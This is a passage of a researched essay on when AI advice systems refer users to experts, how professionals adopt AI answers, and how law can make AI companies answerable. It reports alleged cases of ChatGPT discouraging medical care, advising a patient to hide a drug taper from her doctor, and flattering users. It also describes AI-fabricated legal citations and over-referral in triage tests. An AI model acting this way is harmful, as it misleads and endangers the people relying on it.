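A notice that the system lacks a fact or could not open a file still leaves the user without a reliable answer. A qualified expert can supply one in two ways. Referral means the system directs the user to a human because it should not settle the question itself. Adoption means a licensed professional checks the AI's answer, issues it as their own opinion, and is liable for it.

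### Two triggers for referral

The Stanford Law School essay that describes four stages from information to advice also proposes two triggers for slowing or stopping a conversation.

A boundary trigger fires when the system is about to make a recommendation for the user's own case or write a document for them to file or sign. The system then asks which state's or court's rules apply, and requests any other missing facts that depend on the answer. It separates the user's claims from what the records show, raises opposing arguments and states how confident it is.

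The system stops working on the task and directs the user to a licensed lawyer when the conversation reveals a heightened-risk trigger: a deadline, possible criminal charges, a final judgment against the user, or a lawyer who already represents them.

Kahana, who wrote the essay, thinks Dela Torre's conversation would have triggered both. Dela Torre wanted a court motion, a judge had dismissed her case for good, and she had a lawyer. But she had already rejected that lawyer's advice, so a referral would probably have helped only if it had sent her to a different one.

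Kahana argues that the boundary steps are not legal practice, because asking questions and sorting facts reaches no conclusion about the user's case. But a recommendation made afterwards would still be legal practice in Illinois, so the proposal does not make clear what the user gains by answering the questions.

The heightened-risk trigger is also broad, because most legal disputes involve a deadline. A tenant with ten days to respond to an eviction notice would get a referral instead of help, although Kahana wants to preserve help for people who cannot afford a lawyer. A list of warning signs provides no way to compare what the user stands to lose with what the expert would cost.

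### A rule for deciding when to refer

A simple rule does weigh them. The system should refer the user when

p_A·L·(1 − r_A) > p_E·L·(1 − r_E) + C

Here p is the chance that the advice is wrong, L is the loss if it is, and r is the share of that loss the user could recover. A and E stand for the AI and the expert, and C is the expert's cost. The left side is the user's expected loss from relying on the AI, and the right side is the expected loss from relying on the expert, plus the expert's cost.

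Suppose the AI is wrong 4% of the time and the expert, who charges $300, is wrong 1% of the time. If the advice is wrong, the user could recover half the loss from the expert but nothing from the AI company.

| Loss if the advice is wrong | Expected cost with the AI | Expected cost with the expert | Refer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | $800 | $100 + $300 = $400 | Yes |
| $2,000 | $80 | $10 + $300 = $310 | No |

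With these figures, referral is worth the fee once the possible loss exceeds about $8,600. Most of the benefit comes from the expert's lower error rate. If the user could recover nothing from the expert either, which is closer to what happened to most negligently injured patients in the American studies, the threshold would rise only to $10,000. If the AI were as accurate as the expert, the chance of compensation alone would justify the fee only for losses above $60,000. More accurate systems should therefore refer people less often.

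The estimated chance of error has to be specific to the user's question and include the risk that the user has left something out. A system that is right 96% of the time on average may almost always be right about a filing deadline but do little better than guessing about an unusual lease. Disagreement between several models may be a warning sign, and *Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries* (2026) examines it as a reason to send a case to a human.

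The loss should include harm to other people. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT-Drafted Legal Filings Could Drown Unprepared Companies* (2026) counts 74 filings by Dela Torre, which Nippon had to pay lawyers to answer. Some losses are also far larger than any fee. If a death counts as a loss of $10 million, a $300 consultation is worthwhile when it cuts the risk of a fatal mistake by 3 in 100,000.

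### How well current models refer people

Medicine has the best evidence on referral because researchers can compare a model's advice with doctors' triage, their judgement of how soon a patient needs care. Under-triage means advising less urgent care than the patient needs, and over-triage means advising more urgent care than needed. Many people now use chatbots to help with this judgement. *CARE-Bench* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) cites a poll in which 32% of American adults had used a chatbot for health information in the past year. Of those, 41% said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a professional.

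*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) describes the most widely reported test, which gave OpenAI's consumer health tool 60 written cases in 16 versions each. In 33 of 64 responses about clear emergencies (52%), the tool advised seeing a doctor within 24–48 hours instead of going to an emergency department. It also advised seeing a doctor in 83 of 128 responses (65%) about patients who could safely have stayed at home.

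The 52% figure comes from just two illnesses, an asthma attack and a dangerous complication of diabetes called ketoacidosis. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In a separate check on four textbook emergencies, including stroke and severe allergic reaction, the tool made no such errors in 128 responses. OpenAI told Pulse, a publication for British family doctors, that the study did not reflect how people typically use the product.

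Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, tested six other models on the same emergency cases. In the original exam-style format, where the models had to choose one of four letters, they under-triaged 17% of the time. The rate was 50% when they answered patient-style messages in their own words, and 21% when they answered the same messages with a single letter. In all of the free-text "errors", the models advised prompt medical care, and they often told the patient to go to the emergency department if a reading was high or symptoms returned. A doctor who reviewed some of the answers also doubted that the asthma patient had to go to an emergency department.

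The 52% is therefore a poor estimate of how often chatbots miss emergencies. Conditional advice is still risky because the patient has to check the condition and act on it. People in the Oxford trial often failed to use a chatbot's correct suggestions.

Hua and colleagues tested something closer to a conversation. Their cases reveal a patient's story in up to three steps, so the right response is sometimes to ask a question. These are the results for four of the 11 models after a short instruction to be brief, safe and focused on action:

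| Model | Missed care | Unnecessary care |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4.8% | 48.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 5.5% | 56.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 17.8% | 35.0% |
| Gemini Pro | 63.7% | 14.6% |

"Missed care" is the share of patients who needed a professional but whom the model didn't refer to one. "Unnecessary care" is the share of all other patients whom the model did refer, including those it should have questioned first. Without the instruction, GPT-5.5 had a missed care rate of 23.3% and an unnecessary care rate of 43.1%, so the instruction mostly replaced one kind of error with the other. Even with the instruction, the 11 models asked for more information in only 33.5% of the cases where that was the right step.

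These rates may be too high. GPT-5.5 helped write the cases and classified the responses, and a length limit may have cut some answers short. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* reports much lower rates for questions about breathing problems. ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 4.7% of the time, Gemini 3.5 Flash 9.3% and Grok 4.1 13.3%, while over-triage ranged from 5% to 7%. For high-risk cases, under-triage rose to 8%, 16% and 22%, respectively. A developer can't assume that a good result in one area of medicine will carry over to another.

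Human triage is imperfect too. In *Should we leave paediatric emergency triage to artificial intelligence?*, nurses matched doctors' urgency ratings for 53.1% of patients, while the older GPT-4o matched them for 76.1% and Grok 3 for 47.0%. Dentists did better than the models in *Dental-TriageBench* (2026). They referred slightly too many patients to specialists but missed far fewer necessary referrals than the models did.

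Some over-referral is worth accepting. Ashour and El-Banna (2026), in *Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning*, modelled AI-assisted triage in emergency departments. Under their assumptions, it would miss 12 to 38 fewer critical illnesses per 10,000 visits and raise 45 to 120 more false alarms. Under the decision rule, catching one more critical illness justifies a few extra examinations. Sending more than half of the people with minor complaints to a doctor is harder to justify, because they wait, pay and take up appointments.

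A referral trigger should also depend on the right facts. ChatGPT Health can display a banner with a crisis line when a user describes suicidal thoughts. Ramaswamy and colleagues found that the banner appeared in all 16 responses about one patient when the message described only symptoms, but in none of the 16 when they added normal test results, which had no bearing on whether the patient needed help.

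### When the user cannot reach an expert

A referral is no use to someone who cannot afford a lawyer or lives hours from a clinic. For this person, the alternative to the AI's answer is their own guess. Suppose they have $20,000 at stake and would be wrong 20% of the time without advice. Their expected loss is $4,000 if they guess, $800 if they rely on the AI, and $400 if they see the expert. At least 89% of users would have to see the expert for a system that withholds its answer and refers everyone to do better than one that simply answers.

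The system can give its provisional answer together with the referral, so that users who never see the expert still have an answer. Those who do see the expert lose nothing. The exception is an answer that might persuade someone not to go. For example, a person with chest pain should read "call an ambulance" first, and may not need a list of harmless explanations.

The system should also suggest somewhere the user can realistically go. Ramaswamy and colleagues added statements about insurance, transport or work to some cases and found no significant effect on how urgently ChatGPT Health advised care. Although advice about urgency should not depend on a user's insurance, advice about where to go often should. Telling the tenant to "consult a lawyer" is much less useful than giving them the number of a legal aid office and the date by which to call it.

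The system can also save the expert time by collecting the facts in advance. In a study funded by Google's parent company, 98 patients at a Boston clinic described their problems to a chatbot up to five days before an appointment. Hits Radio's *Study says AI chatbots could safely help diagnose patients before GPs* reports that their doctors received the transcripts. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) adds that doctors watched every conversation and never had to stop one on safety grounds, although up to six conversations needed a correction or addition from them. Without a group of patients who skipped the chatbot, the study cannot show whether the appointments went better than usual.

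Good referral advice can change what people do. Xi (2026), writing on the medical research site 2 Minute Medicine, summarises a study by Cotte and colleagues in which an AI symptom checker made patients less uncertain and led them to use health services more appropriately.

### What a professional must do before adopting an answer

In adoption, the professional starts from the AI's draft, which can make an opinion cheaper so that more people can afford it. The professional's duties stay the same. The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, issued in July 2024, warns lawyers that relying on a generative AI tool's output without appropriate independent verification "could violate the duty to provide competent representation", as quoted by Vaquill, a legal AI company.

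How much verification is appropriate depends on the tool and the task, and the opinion suggests that a lawyer's past experience with a tool may justify checking less. An article in the National Law Review objects that the opinion itself calls these tools "a rapidly moving target", so experience with an earlier version may not apply to the current one. The objection is strong, especially since a lawyer who never checked closely may think the tool's record is better than it is. The Oklahoma Bar Association's journal more simply advises verifying AI answers independently every time.

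The Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the bodies that license American doctors, took a similar position in 2024. It said that doctors remain responsible when they use AI and should be able to give a rationale for following its recommendation. For example, a doctor who follows an AI's recommendation of ibuprofen should be able to explain why the drug is safe given the patient's kidney function and blood pressure tablets, rather than say only that the system advised it.

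### Lawyers who signed without checking

Courts have punished many lawyers for filing AI-generated citations to cases that do not exist. The best-known example is Mata v. Avianca, in which a New York judge imposed a $5,000 penalty in 2023. Penalties have since become heavier:

- In Lacey v. State Farm (May 2025), a lawyer used AI to prepare an outline and sent it to colleagues at another firm, who put it into a brief. Nobody checked the citations. About nine of the 27 were wrong, and at least two of the cases did not exist. The two firms had to pay about $31,000.
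- In Johnson v. Dunn (July 2025), a federal judge in Alabama publicly reprimanded three lawyers, removed them from the case and referred them to the state bar. Only one of them had used ChatGPT.
- In Noland v. Land of the Free (September 2025), a California appeals court fined a lawyer $10,000 because 21 of the 23 quotations in his opening brief were fabricated. He had used ChatGPT to improve his draft and had not read the result before filing it.

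These lawyers had the training to spot the errors and risked their money and reputations by signing, but they skipped a check that takes a few minutes per case. A lawyer who does not look up a citation is unlikely to notice a subtler problem, such as a real decision that a higher court has since overturned.

Sanctions cannot show how often lawyers make such mistakes, because courts catch only some of them and invented cases are the easiest to prove. Controlled trials better show how professionals respond to wrong AI advice, and most of them involve doctors.

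### Doctors who accepted wrong advice

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 doctors working in dermatology to answer 16 questions each. The doctors first answered alone, then saw an answer from an AI system called CORA, with links to its sources. They judged whether the sources supported CORA's answer and could change their own.

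Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The doctors corrected 110 wrong answers after seeing CORA's, and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. What they thought of the sources made a large difference:

| Situation | At least one source seemed to support CORA | No source seemed to |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor wrong, CORA right: doctor switched to CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Doctor right, CORA wrong: doctor gave up the right answer | 15 of 23 (65%) | 2 of 25 (8%) |

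Links to sources therefore do not guarantee a careful review. The researchers did not assign the support at random, though, so some doctors may have judged a source supportive because CORA's answer had already convinced them. The numbers in the second row are also small.

The study's counts also imply that CORA was right in about 88% of the 736 decisions, so the doctors would have scored higher if they had accepted every answer instead of using their judgement. Other trials have found something similar. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 doctors scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning with a language model and 74% without it, while the model alone scored 16 percentage points above the unaided group. *AI Consilium* (2026) reports that in a 2026 trial, AI help improved doctors' diagnoses, but doctors with AI were not clearly better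 than the AI alone.

Experience only partly protects experts from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced radiologists and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones. A real product would probably make fewer mistakes, but it may be even harder to stay alert for rarer mistakes.

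Doctors may be more careful with real patients. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a trial in which a chatbot interviewed patients before they saw a specialist. The researchers could not tell apart the notes of doctors who had received the chatbot's report and those of doctors who had not. This suggests that the doctors did not simply copy the report, though they may have paid it little attention.

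### Whether a signature adds judgment

A professional's signature adds judgment only if the professional makes the advice better. The AI that is wrong 4% of the time would give 40 wrong answers in 1,000. A reviewer who corrects half of those but spoils 2% of the 960 right answers would remove 20 errors and add about 19, leaving clients with about 39 wrong answers. A reviewer who corrects three-quarters of the errors and spoils only 0.5% of the right answers would leave about 15.

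The first reviewer's clients still benefit because they have someone to sue. If they could recover half their losses, the expected cost of relying on an answer with $20,000 at stake would fall from $800 to about $390. Nearly all of that saving comes from compensation, though, so clients who think they are paying for a second opinion are not getting one. The reviewer takes the blame for errors that the working conditions may have made almost impossible to catch.

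A firm can test whether its reviewers improve on the AI's answers by mixing unmarked answers with known errors into their normal workload. It can count how many of the errors reviewers correct and how many right answers they make wrong. It should then compare the final error rate with the AI's own. The firm must remove the planted errors before anything reaches a client. It can also ask reviewers to defend a few opinions without the AI's text, as they would have to in court.

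Reviewers need enough time to check each answer. Someone who must approve 100 answers in an eight-hour day has less than five minutes for each. Checking the 27 citations in the Lacey brief at ten minutes apiece would have taken four and a half hours. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* notes that people defer to AI more when its answers are harder to verify, so the hardest questions need the most time. A firm that sets the same target for every answer will review those questions least well.

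Reviewers should also be independent of the AI's answer and of the firm's interest in approving it. Their pay should not depend on how many answers they approve, and they should work from the client's own documents, since an AI summary may leave out the decisive letter. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research showing that people are less likely to rely on AI uncritically when they have to decide before seeing its recommendation. This precaution is not enough by itself, since the doctors in Chanda's study decided first and many still gave up correct answers. The study had no group that saw CORA's answer first, so it cannot show how much the precaution helped.

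Forming an opinion from scratch can take a professional almost as long as working without the AI, which would remove most of the savings. As a reasonable compromise, the professional can settle the decisive question independently and let the AI draft the rest. If a tenant wants to leave a lease, a solicitor could read the termination clause and the landlord's letter, decide whether the tenant can leave, and only then open the AI's draft. If the draft reaches a different conclusion, the solicitor should find out why before signing. Even this will cost too much for many small questions, which is one reason some regulators have authorized services to advise without a professional reviewing each case.

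## Making a company answerable for the advice

If no professional has adopted an AI system's answer, a user who suffers a loss by following it can usually turn only to the company behind the system. Companies seldom promise to take responsibility for individual answers, and many tell users not to rely on them. The user therefore needs a law that makes the company responsible anyway, and enough evidence to support a claim under it.

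### Air Canada's chatbot

The best-known early case is Moffatt v. Air Canada (2024). After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on the airline's website about bereavement fares. It told him he could buy a ticket immediately and claim the discount within 90 days. Air Canada refused to refund the difference because its policy did not allow claims after travel.

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot had told a customer. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, took this to mean that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and disagreed. It ruled that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site. The chatbot's reply had linked to the correct policy, but the tribunal saw no reason why a customer should trust one part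 of the site over another.

Moffatt had kept a screenshot of the chat. He won about C$812, including interest and fees, for negligent misrepresentation, a claim that derives from Hedley Byrne.

The decision does not bind other courts, and the facts were unusually simple. Air Canada's chatbot had misdescribed the airline's own policy, which the tribunal could look up. The case makes it hard for a company to argue that its chatbot is responsible for its own statements. It offers much less guidance on how careful a company must be when the right answer requires professional judgement.

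### The medical suits against OpenAI

Patients and their families have since brought much more serious claims. Three lawsuits from 2026 accuse OpenAI of giving medical advice without a licence. The accounts that follow are allegations, not court findings.

Scott Winters, a 55-year-old pastor with bowel and prostate problems, sued in San Francisco in July. According to Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026), he first asked ChatGPT general questions. When he asked about a numb thigh in October 2024, it told him to consult a healthcare provider. In 2025 it interpreted his test results and offered treatment plans, and its disclaimers became rarer as the conversations grew longer.

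Winters then developed dizzy spells. ChatGPT allegedly told him to stay in his recliner and not to consider them serious until he had at least 8 to 10 more. When he later asked about a tenderness in his groin, ChatGPT replied that it was probably "not something dangerous". Hours later, on 13 July 2025, he nearly died from blood clots in his lungs, which his doctors thought his immobility had probably caused. ARY News' *ChatGPT advice kept man from seeking medical treatment* (2026) adds that ChatGPT later urged him to avoid the rehabilitation programme his doctors recommended.

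Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* reports that the family of a man who died of an overdose sued OpenAI over drug advice ChatGPT allegedly gave him. That suit came before the one that The Next Web's *OpenAI sued over ChatGPT's 'dangerous' medical advice* called the first of its kind.

The parents of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer with epilepsy, sued OpenAI in October. EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026) sets out their allegations. Amazon had told Wan that it was eliminating her job, and she worried that her medicine, lamotrigine, would affect her speech in interviews. In January 2026 ChatGPT gave her a plan to reduce her daily dose from 400 milligrams to zero over about 25 days. It advised her not to tell her doctor and praised her for declining a blood test that would have measured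 her level of the drug. She died on or about 12 February. The medical examiner gave the cause as sudden unexpected death in epilepsy.

The third claimant is David Rosenthal, a 39-year-old from Washington state. CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* reports his allegation that ChatGPT helped him choose medicines and doses and reassured him when he decided to ignore his doctor. He went into hospital with mental health problems soon after he began consulting ChatGPT.

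OpenAI has responded publicly to the first two suits. After Winters sued, its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said that ChatGPT is not a doctor and that people should never use it as a substitute for medical care. He added that treating chatbots as "the whole story" behind people's medical decisions oversimplifies the problem. He called Wan's death "incredibly heartbreaking" and said that she had used an older version of ChatGPT that was no longer available.

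That version, GPT-4o, has been retired, which is relevant to whether a court should order changes to today's ChatGPT but not to whether the old version was defective. The point about other influences is stronger, because Winters had seen many doctors before he relied on ChatGPT and Wan had a doctor while she was reducing her dose. EconoTimes noted in late October that no court had decided the Wan family's claims.

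Matthew Bergman, one of Winters's lawyers, says in Tech Justice Law's *Pastor Seeks Accountability After ChatGPT Allegedly Discouraged Him From Seeking Medical Care* that ChatGPT "acted like a medical authority while having none of the responsibility". Whether OpenAI has that responsibility depends on which kind of claim the courts accept.

### How the legal routes compare

There are five main ways to make a company answer for its system's advice:

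| Route | Who pays | What someone has to show | Most useful records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The company compensates the injured person | The company owed a duty of care, was careless and caused the loss | The conversation, and the company's safety tests and decisions |
| Product liability | The maker compensates the injured person | The product was defective or lacked a proper warning, and this caused the injury | The exact version, its test results and safer designs the company could have used |
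| Consumer protection | The company pays refunds or penalties, or changes its conduct | The company misled customers or treated them unfairly | Advertisements, on-screen notices and the evidence behind them |
| Unauthorized practice | The company faces a fine or an order to stop | It did work reserved for licence holders | The conversation, including any claim to hold a licence |
| Authorization with conditions | The authorized provider or its insurer | The provider fell below the required standard or broke a condition | The logs and audits that the regulator requires |

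The result of a negligence claim may depend on whom the court compares the company with. Winters's lawyers want chatbots held to the standard of a licensed physician, according to The Next Web, but their complaint uses the standard of a "reasonably prudent technology company." A single answer that no competent doctor would give could breach the physician's standard, but under the company standard OpenAI could defend that answer by showing that it had tested the system properly and that such mistakes were rare.

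Rare mistakes can still hurt many people. OpenAI says that 40 million users ask ChatGPT health questions every day, so if 1% received a bad answer, that would be 400,000 people a day. The physician's standard is closer to what accountable authority requires, because a patient relies on a particular answer, not on the system's average performance. That standard would also cost the company far more.

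Consumer protection law avoids this problem because a regulator can act on a misleading claim without proving that anyone was hurt. The American company DoNotPay advertised its chatbot as "the world's first robot lawyer". The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, alleged that the company had never tested whether the chatbot's work was as good as a lawyer's. In 2025, the FTC finalized an order requiring DoNotPay to pay $193,000 and stop making such claims without evidence.

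States can sue too. The Florida Attorney General has brought claims against OpenAI under state statute and common law. Lawyers at McDermott warn in Law360's *State AI Safety Laws Raise New Liabilities For Healthcare Cos* that new state laws could also make healthcare companies liable to consumers when they use another firm's AI.

These actions rarely pay for an injury. Under California's unfair competition law, for example, Winters can ask for restitution and a court order. He may have paid little or nothing for ChatGPT, so he argues that he paid OpenAI with his data. He needs to win on negligence or product liability to recover the cost of years of medical care.

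### Whether advice can be a defective product

In a strict product liability claim, the injured person has to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury, without having to prove carelessness. This helps people who cannot find out what happened inside an AI company, but courts have long been reluctant to treat information as a product.

In Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons (1991), two people who relied on a mushroom encyclopedia ate poisonous mushrooms and needed liver transplants. An American federal appeals court held that product liability law covers the physical book but not the ideas in it. In 2021, the EU's highest court also held that bad advice did not make an Austrian newspaper a defective product. The newspaper had told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes.

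Claimants against AI companies try to avoid these decisions by challenging the system's design. The Tech Justice Law complaint lists GPT-4o's human-like manner, sycophancy, stored memories and tendency to prolong conversations. It also argues that OpenAI, which had systems that could stop a conversation over copyright, could have done the same in a medical emergency. In Stanford Law School's essay on sycophancy, Kahana similarly treats Nippon Life v. OpenAI as a product case because nothing in ChatGPT's design stopped it from reaching legal conclusions about Dela Torre's case.

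Some judges are open to this argument. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), a judge let most of a family's claims against Character.AI go ahead and rejected the company's argument that the First Amendment protected its chatbot's output. The judge allowed product claims about the app's design rather than the ideas its characters expressed. Character.AI later agreed to settle, so no appeal court ruled on that distinction. McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025), a law firm's bulletin, describes the claims in this growing group of cases as novel.

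The distinction makes sense for chatbots. A publisher prints the same page for every reader, whereas an AI company decides how its system will respond to each user's hopes and symptoms. The company can also test those responses thousands of times before release. One bad answer is weak evidence of a defect, but if testers gave the same version of a chatbot 200 similar cases and it discouraged patients from seeking care in 60 of them, a court could reasonably call the design defective.

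The EU's revised Product Liability Directive makes such claims easier for products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and it expressly covers software and AI systems. A court can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant may only have to show that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely. A company cannot exclude this liability in its terms of use.

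The directive covers death, injury, recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or data. It does not cover purely financial losses, so a tenant who paid rent needlessly because of bad advice would need another legal basis for a claim. Its preamble also says that information is not a product. European courts will therefore have to decide whether to treat a chatbot's bad medical advice as a product defect, like a fault in a device, or as information, like a misprint in a newspaper column.

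### What a missing licence proves

Winters uses the ban on unlicensed medicine to support his negligence claim. Under California's Evidence Code, a court presumes that a defendant was careless if the defendant broke a law, the breach caused the injury, the law was meant to prevent that kind of injury, and the injured person belongs to the group the law protects. The defendant then has to prove that it took reasonable care.

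The complaint relies on California's ban on practising medicine without a licence and on AB 489, the state's law against AI systems that imply they are licensed. AB 489 took effect almost six months after Winters's embolism, so it seems a weak basis for his damages. The older ban was already in force, but as in the Nippon case, a court must decide whether a company practises a profession when its program gives the advice.

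Even a clear breach may not show that the lack of a licence caused the injury. In Brown v. Shyne (1926), a patient became paralysed after treatment by an unlicensed chiropractor, and New York's highest court held that the patient still had to show that the treatment itself was careless. New York later changed this rule for unlicensed medicine, and California's presumption also helps claimants prove carelessness, but Winters must still prove causation.

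The Wan case fits the licensing laws better. California lets unlicensed people offer some health services if they disclose that they have no licence, but the exemption does not cover advice to stop taking prescribed drugs. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports that Wan's parents allege ChatGPT was effectively practising medicine when it designed the schedule for reducing her dose. If California's rules apply, a notice that ChatGPT is not a doctor would not exempt that schedule.

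### Proving that the advice caused the harm

Wan's parents have to establish two links: that stopping lamotrigine caused her death, and that she would not have stopped without ChatGPT's advice.

Her blood contained 0.64 micrograms of the drug per millilitre, compared with a laboratory range of 3 to 14. This is good evidence that she had almost stopped taking it, but sudden death can also occur in people who take their medicine. Her parents may also have trouble arguing that the dose was reduced too quickly, because the drug's American label recommends reducing it by about half each week over at least two weeks, and the alleged plan took longer. Their better argument may be that she should not have stopped at all without a doctor who could watch for seizures or prescribe something else.

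An invented example shows how the two links combine. Suppose stopping the drug multiplied her risk of sudden death by ten. Nine out of ten such deaths among people in her position would then be due to stopping. Suppose also there is a 70% chance she would have kept taking the drug if ChatGPT had told her to see her neurologist first. The chance that its advice led to her death is then 0.9 × 0.7, or 63%. If the second figure were 50%, the result would be 45%, which is less likely than not. Courts do not normally multiply probabilities like this, and California courts often ask only whether the defendant's conduct was a "substantial factor" in the harm, but a claim can still fail if the second link is weak.

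The chat logs are the best evidence of that second link. 凤凰网's *华人女工程师停用癫痫药后死亡 家属起诉OpenAI称ChatGPT指导减药* (2026), a Chinese news report, says a New York Times analysis of the logs found that Wan had expressed worry about reducing her dose at least 158 times. When she described confusion and memory gaps, ChatGPT attributed them to her brain readjusting. Someone who raised a worry so often might well have listened to a different answer. OpenAI could reply that she continued despite her own serious doubts.

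Logs may make causation somewhat easier to prove against an AI company than against a doctor. A chatbot leaves a verbatim record, often of the user's reasons as well as the advice, whereas a consultation often leaves only a short note and two people's memories of what they said.

### Bans and penalties

Some lawmakers try to prevent the advice rather than deal with its effects afterwards. Ruder lists seven states that ban AI therapy chatbots, but the laws vary. Illinois bars AI systems from providing therapy or making therapeutic decisions, with fines of up to $10,000 per violation, but lets licensed therapists use AI for supporting tasks such as paperwork. Nevada's law focuses on companies that present their AI as able to provide mental health care, with penalties of up to $15,000.

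Fines like these do not depend on whether a patient got worse, so they are easier to enforce. But the patient does not receive the money, and a ban also stops answers that would have helped.

As introduced in 2025, New York's Senate Bill 7263 would let users sue a chatbot's operator for actual damages if the chatbot gave a substantive response that a person could not lawfully give without a licence. It covers professions including medicine and law, and operators would still be liable if they told users that they were talking to a chatbot. The bill cleared a Senate committee in early 2026.

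The New York bill would solve the problem of whether a program can be a "person", because its test is what would happen if a person had given the same answer. Courts would still have to distinguish general information from professional advice, and a cautious company might block both.

### Authorized services and their insurance

Regulators can also permit a service on condition that someone is accountable for it. In January 2026, Utah announced a pilot with Doctronic, a company whose AI renews prescriptions for people with long-term conditions. The pilot covers about 190 common drugs and excludes painkillers, drugs for attention deficit disorder and injections. Doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug. After that, the AI can renew drugs in that class without a doctor approving each renewal. It refers uncertain cases to a doctor.

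Doctronic obtained malpractice insurance that covers the AI's decisions. The state therefore knows which company is responsible, and an injured patient has an insurance policy to claim against. Prescription renewals are also a sensible place to start, because a human doctor has already chosen the drug. A system that made the original diagnosis would need much more testing.

In 2025, the Solicitors Regulation Authority in England authorized Garfield.Law, a law firm that provides its services through AI. Garfield helps businesses recover debts of up to £10,000 through the small claims court. The client approves each step, and the system does not suggest case law, because the regulator considered invented cases a high risk. Named solicitors are accountable for the firm's work, and the firm must carry the same compulsory insurance as other law firms.

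Garfield's solicitors answer for the system without having to write each letter. This protects clients less than adoption does, since nobody has necessarily exercised judgement about a particular client's letter. But the client can complain about a regulated firm and claim on its insurance, which users of a general chatbot usually cannot do.

Insurance for AI advice is still limited. In 2025 the start-up Armilla launched a policy, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, that covers companies when an AI tool makes costly mistakes. It is designed to pay when the tool performs worse than it did when the insurer assessed it. If a chatbot was wrong 10% of the time then and still is, the policy may not cover a claim from a client who received a wrong answer. Several large American insurers have asked regulators to let them exclude AI from ordinary business policies.

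Malpractice cover is more useful to the person who received the advice, but it may be expensive relative to the price of a cheap service. Suppose one renewal in 100,000 led to a claim for $200,000. The insurer would need $2 per renewal just to cover the claims, half of the $4 that Doctronic charges. If careful testing reduced the risk to one in a million, the cost would fall to 20 cents. An insurer that bases its price on measured errors therefore gives the company a reason to reduce them.

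### Whether liability would make AI less helpful

The main objection to making companies answerable for advice is that they will protect themselves by refusing to answer useful questions. In a hypothetical case, a company's chatbot advises 1,000 people, and the company earns $10 from each. The advice is right for 960 of them and saves each $50, while the other 40 lose $500 each. Users gain $28,000 overall. If the company had to compensate everyone who received a wrong answer, it would earn $10,000 and pay out $20,000, so it would do better to refuse all 1,000.

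The company could charge $25 instead. Most users should accept the higher price, because good advice would still save them $50 and they could recover their losses from bad advice. But it would exclude some of the people who most need cheap help. Limiting liability to careless mistakes would also work. If a quarter of the 40 errors were careless, the company would pay $5,000 and could afford to keep answering at the original price.

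Winters's proposed remedies show why the objection is serious. He wants the court to order that ChatGPT refuse questions about diagnosis and treatment, in a way no user can get around. This would probably have protected him, but it would also stop ChatGPT from telling someone with chest pain what might be wrong. He also wants it to end conversations when someone needs immediate medical help, which is risky because that person may need to ask what to do until the ambulance arrives. A system could instead direct the user to emergency care and then answer only questions about getting there safely.

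As Kahana explains in the Stanford Law School essay, the FTC's proposed policy statement of July 2026 says that a company can deceive consumers by secretly steering a model towards goals they did not ask for. The FTC is mainly worried that state laws, especially liability rules, will push developers to alter accurate answers.

This is a good argument against hidden distortion. If a model assesses a drug as probably safe but exaggerates the danger to protect its developer, it misleads the user. The argument is much weaker against liability for wrong answers, because a company can reduce that liability by making its answers more accurate. An open refusal or a referral need not mislead anyone either.

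Kahana argues that the FTC's reasoning could also apply to sycophancy, since a company that trains its model to keep people talking is pursuing a goal those people did not ask for. The statement does not mention sycophancy or engagement, and Kahana acknowledges that this is an inference. The FTC would still have to prove that the company had misled reasonable consumers about something that mattered to them.

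### Records and complaints

A company cannot explain an answer its system gave if it no longer knows what information the system had at the time. Knowing the model's name is not enough for this. The Tech Justice Law complaint describes several changes to GPT-4o in the first half of 2025, including one in April that let it draw on a user's earlier chats. Winters could have asked GPT-4o the same question in March and July and received advice from systems that behaved quite differently.

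For advice with serious consequences, the company should keep:

1. The full conversation, with times and any files the user uploaded.
2. Any stored memories and hidden instructions that the system used.
3. The exact version of the model and its settings.
4. Searches, calculations and files that failed to open.
5. The warnings and referrals that appeared on the user's screen.
6. The name of the company or professional responsible for the answer.

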